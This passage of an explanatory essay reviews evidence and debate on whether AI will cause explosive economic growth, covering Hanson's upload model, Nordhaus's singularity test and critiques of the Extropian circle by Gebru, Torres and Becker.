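None of this has yet had much effect on output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. If both forecasts are right, firms will need slightly fewer workers, a far smaller change than any in Hanson's model.

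Another economist, William Nordhaus, tested for signs that a singularity was approaching. He reasoned that if machines were becoming good substitutes for workers across the economy, both growth and capital's share of income should be rising. According to Trammell and Korinek's summary, he found that the evidence on balance went against this. Labour's share has fallen in recent decades, especially in the industries that automated most, but growth in rich countries has not risen.

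Such data can't rule out a later acceleration. In Hanson's model, wages rise until machines become cheap enough, then fall, so both he and his critics would predict good wages today. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI but not at most other work. Capabilities in mathematics and programming would then improve quickly while the wider economy hardly changed. This could happen, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because slow economic growth would no longer be evidence against rapid progress in AI.

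Political opposition may also slow AI development. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Hanson had expected competition between countries to defeat attempts to stop uploads. Stopping a particular building is much easier than stopping a technology, but laboratories that need more computers every year also need sites to house them.

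### Did the early circle narrow the debate?

Some critics think these communities have had far too much influence. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the drive to build general AI grew out of a group of movements, including the Extropians, that inherited attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics. They think talk of safe superintelligence helps companies avoid responsibility for harm their products already do. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test those properly. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's visions of superintelligence and space colonies rest on weak science and distract from present problems.

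James Hughes, who had spent years attacking the Extropians' politics from the left, rejected an earlier version of Gebru and Torres's argument. In 2023 he and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory and defended a left-wing tradition of thinking about the future. Hughes's own history supports him on this point, since he and Hanson belonged to much the same circle but disagreed about taxes, basic income and minimum wages for uploads.

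An argument's origin can't show that it is false. Good's intelligence explosion may happen unless ideas get harder to find too quickly, whatever his admirers believed. But origins affect which questions get funded. Open Philanthropy commissioned research on AI timelines to help it choose between causes, and that research uses 30% annual growth as the threshold for explosive growth. An economy that sped up from 3% to 10% would fall far short of this, yet it would double about every seven years and could disrupt millions of jobs. A foundation mainly concerned with wages might have chosen a much lower threshold.

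Economists did take up the question of ownership, which had troubled Hanson's readers from the start. Patrick Francois, commenting on Aghion and colleagues' chapter, wrote that if people became largely redundant as workers, a society's health would depend on whether the owners of machines shared the gains with people who owned only their labour. There is little sign that the extreme scenarios crowded out ordinary research in economics. When Trammell and Korinek surveyed the field in 2020, they found that most studies of AI still dealt with its immediate and moderate effects.
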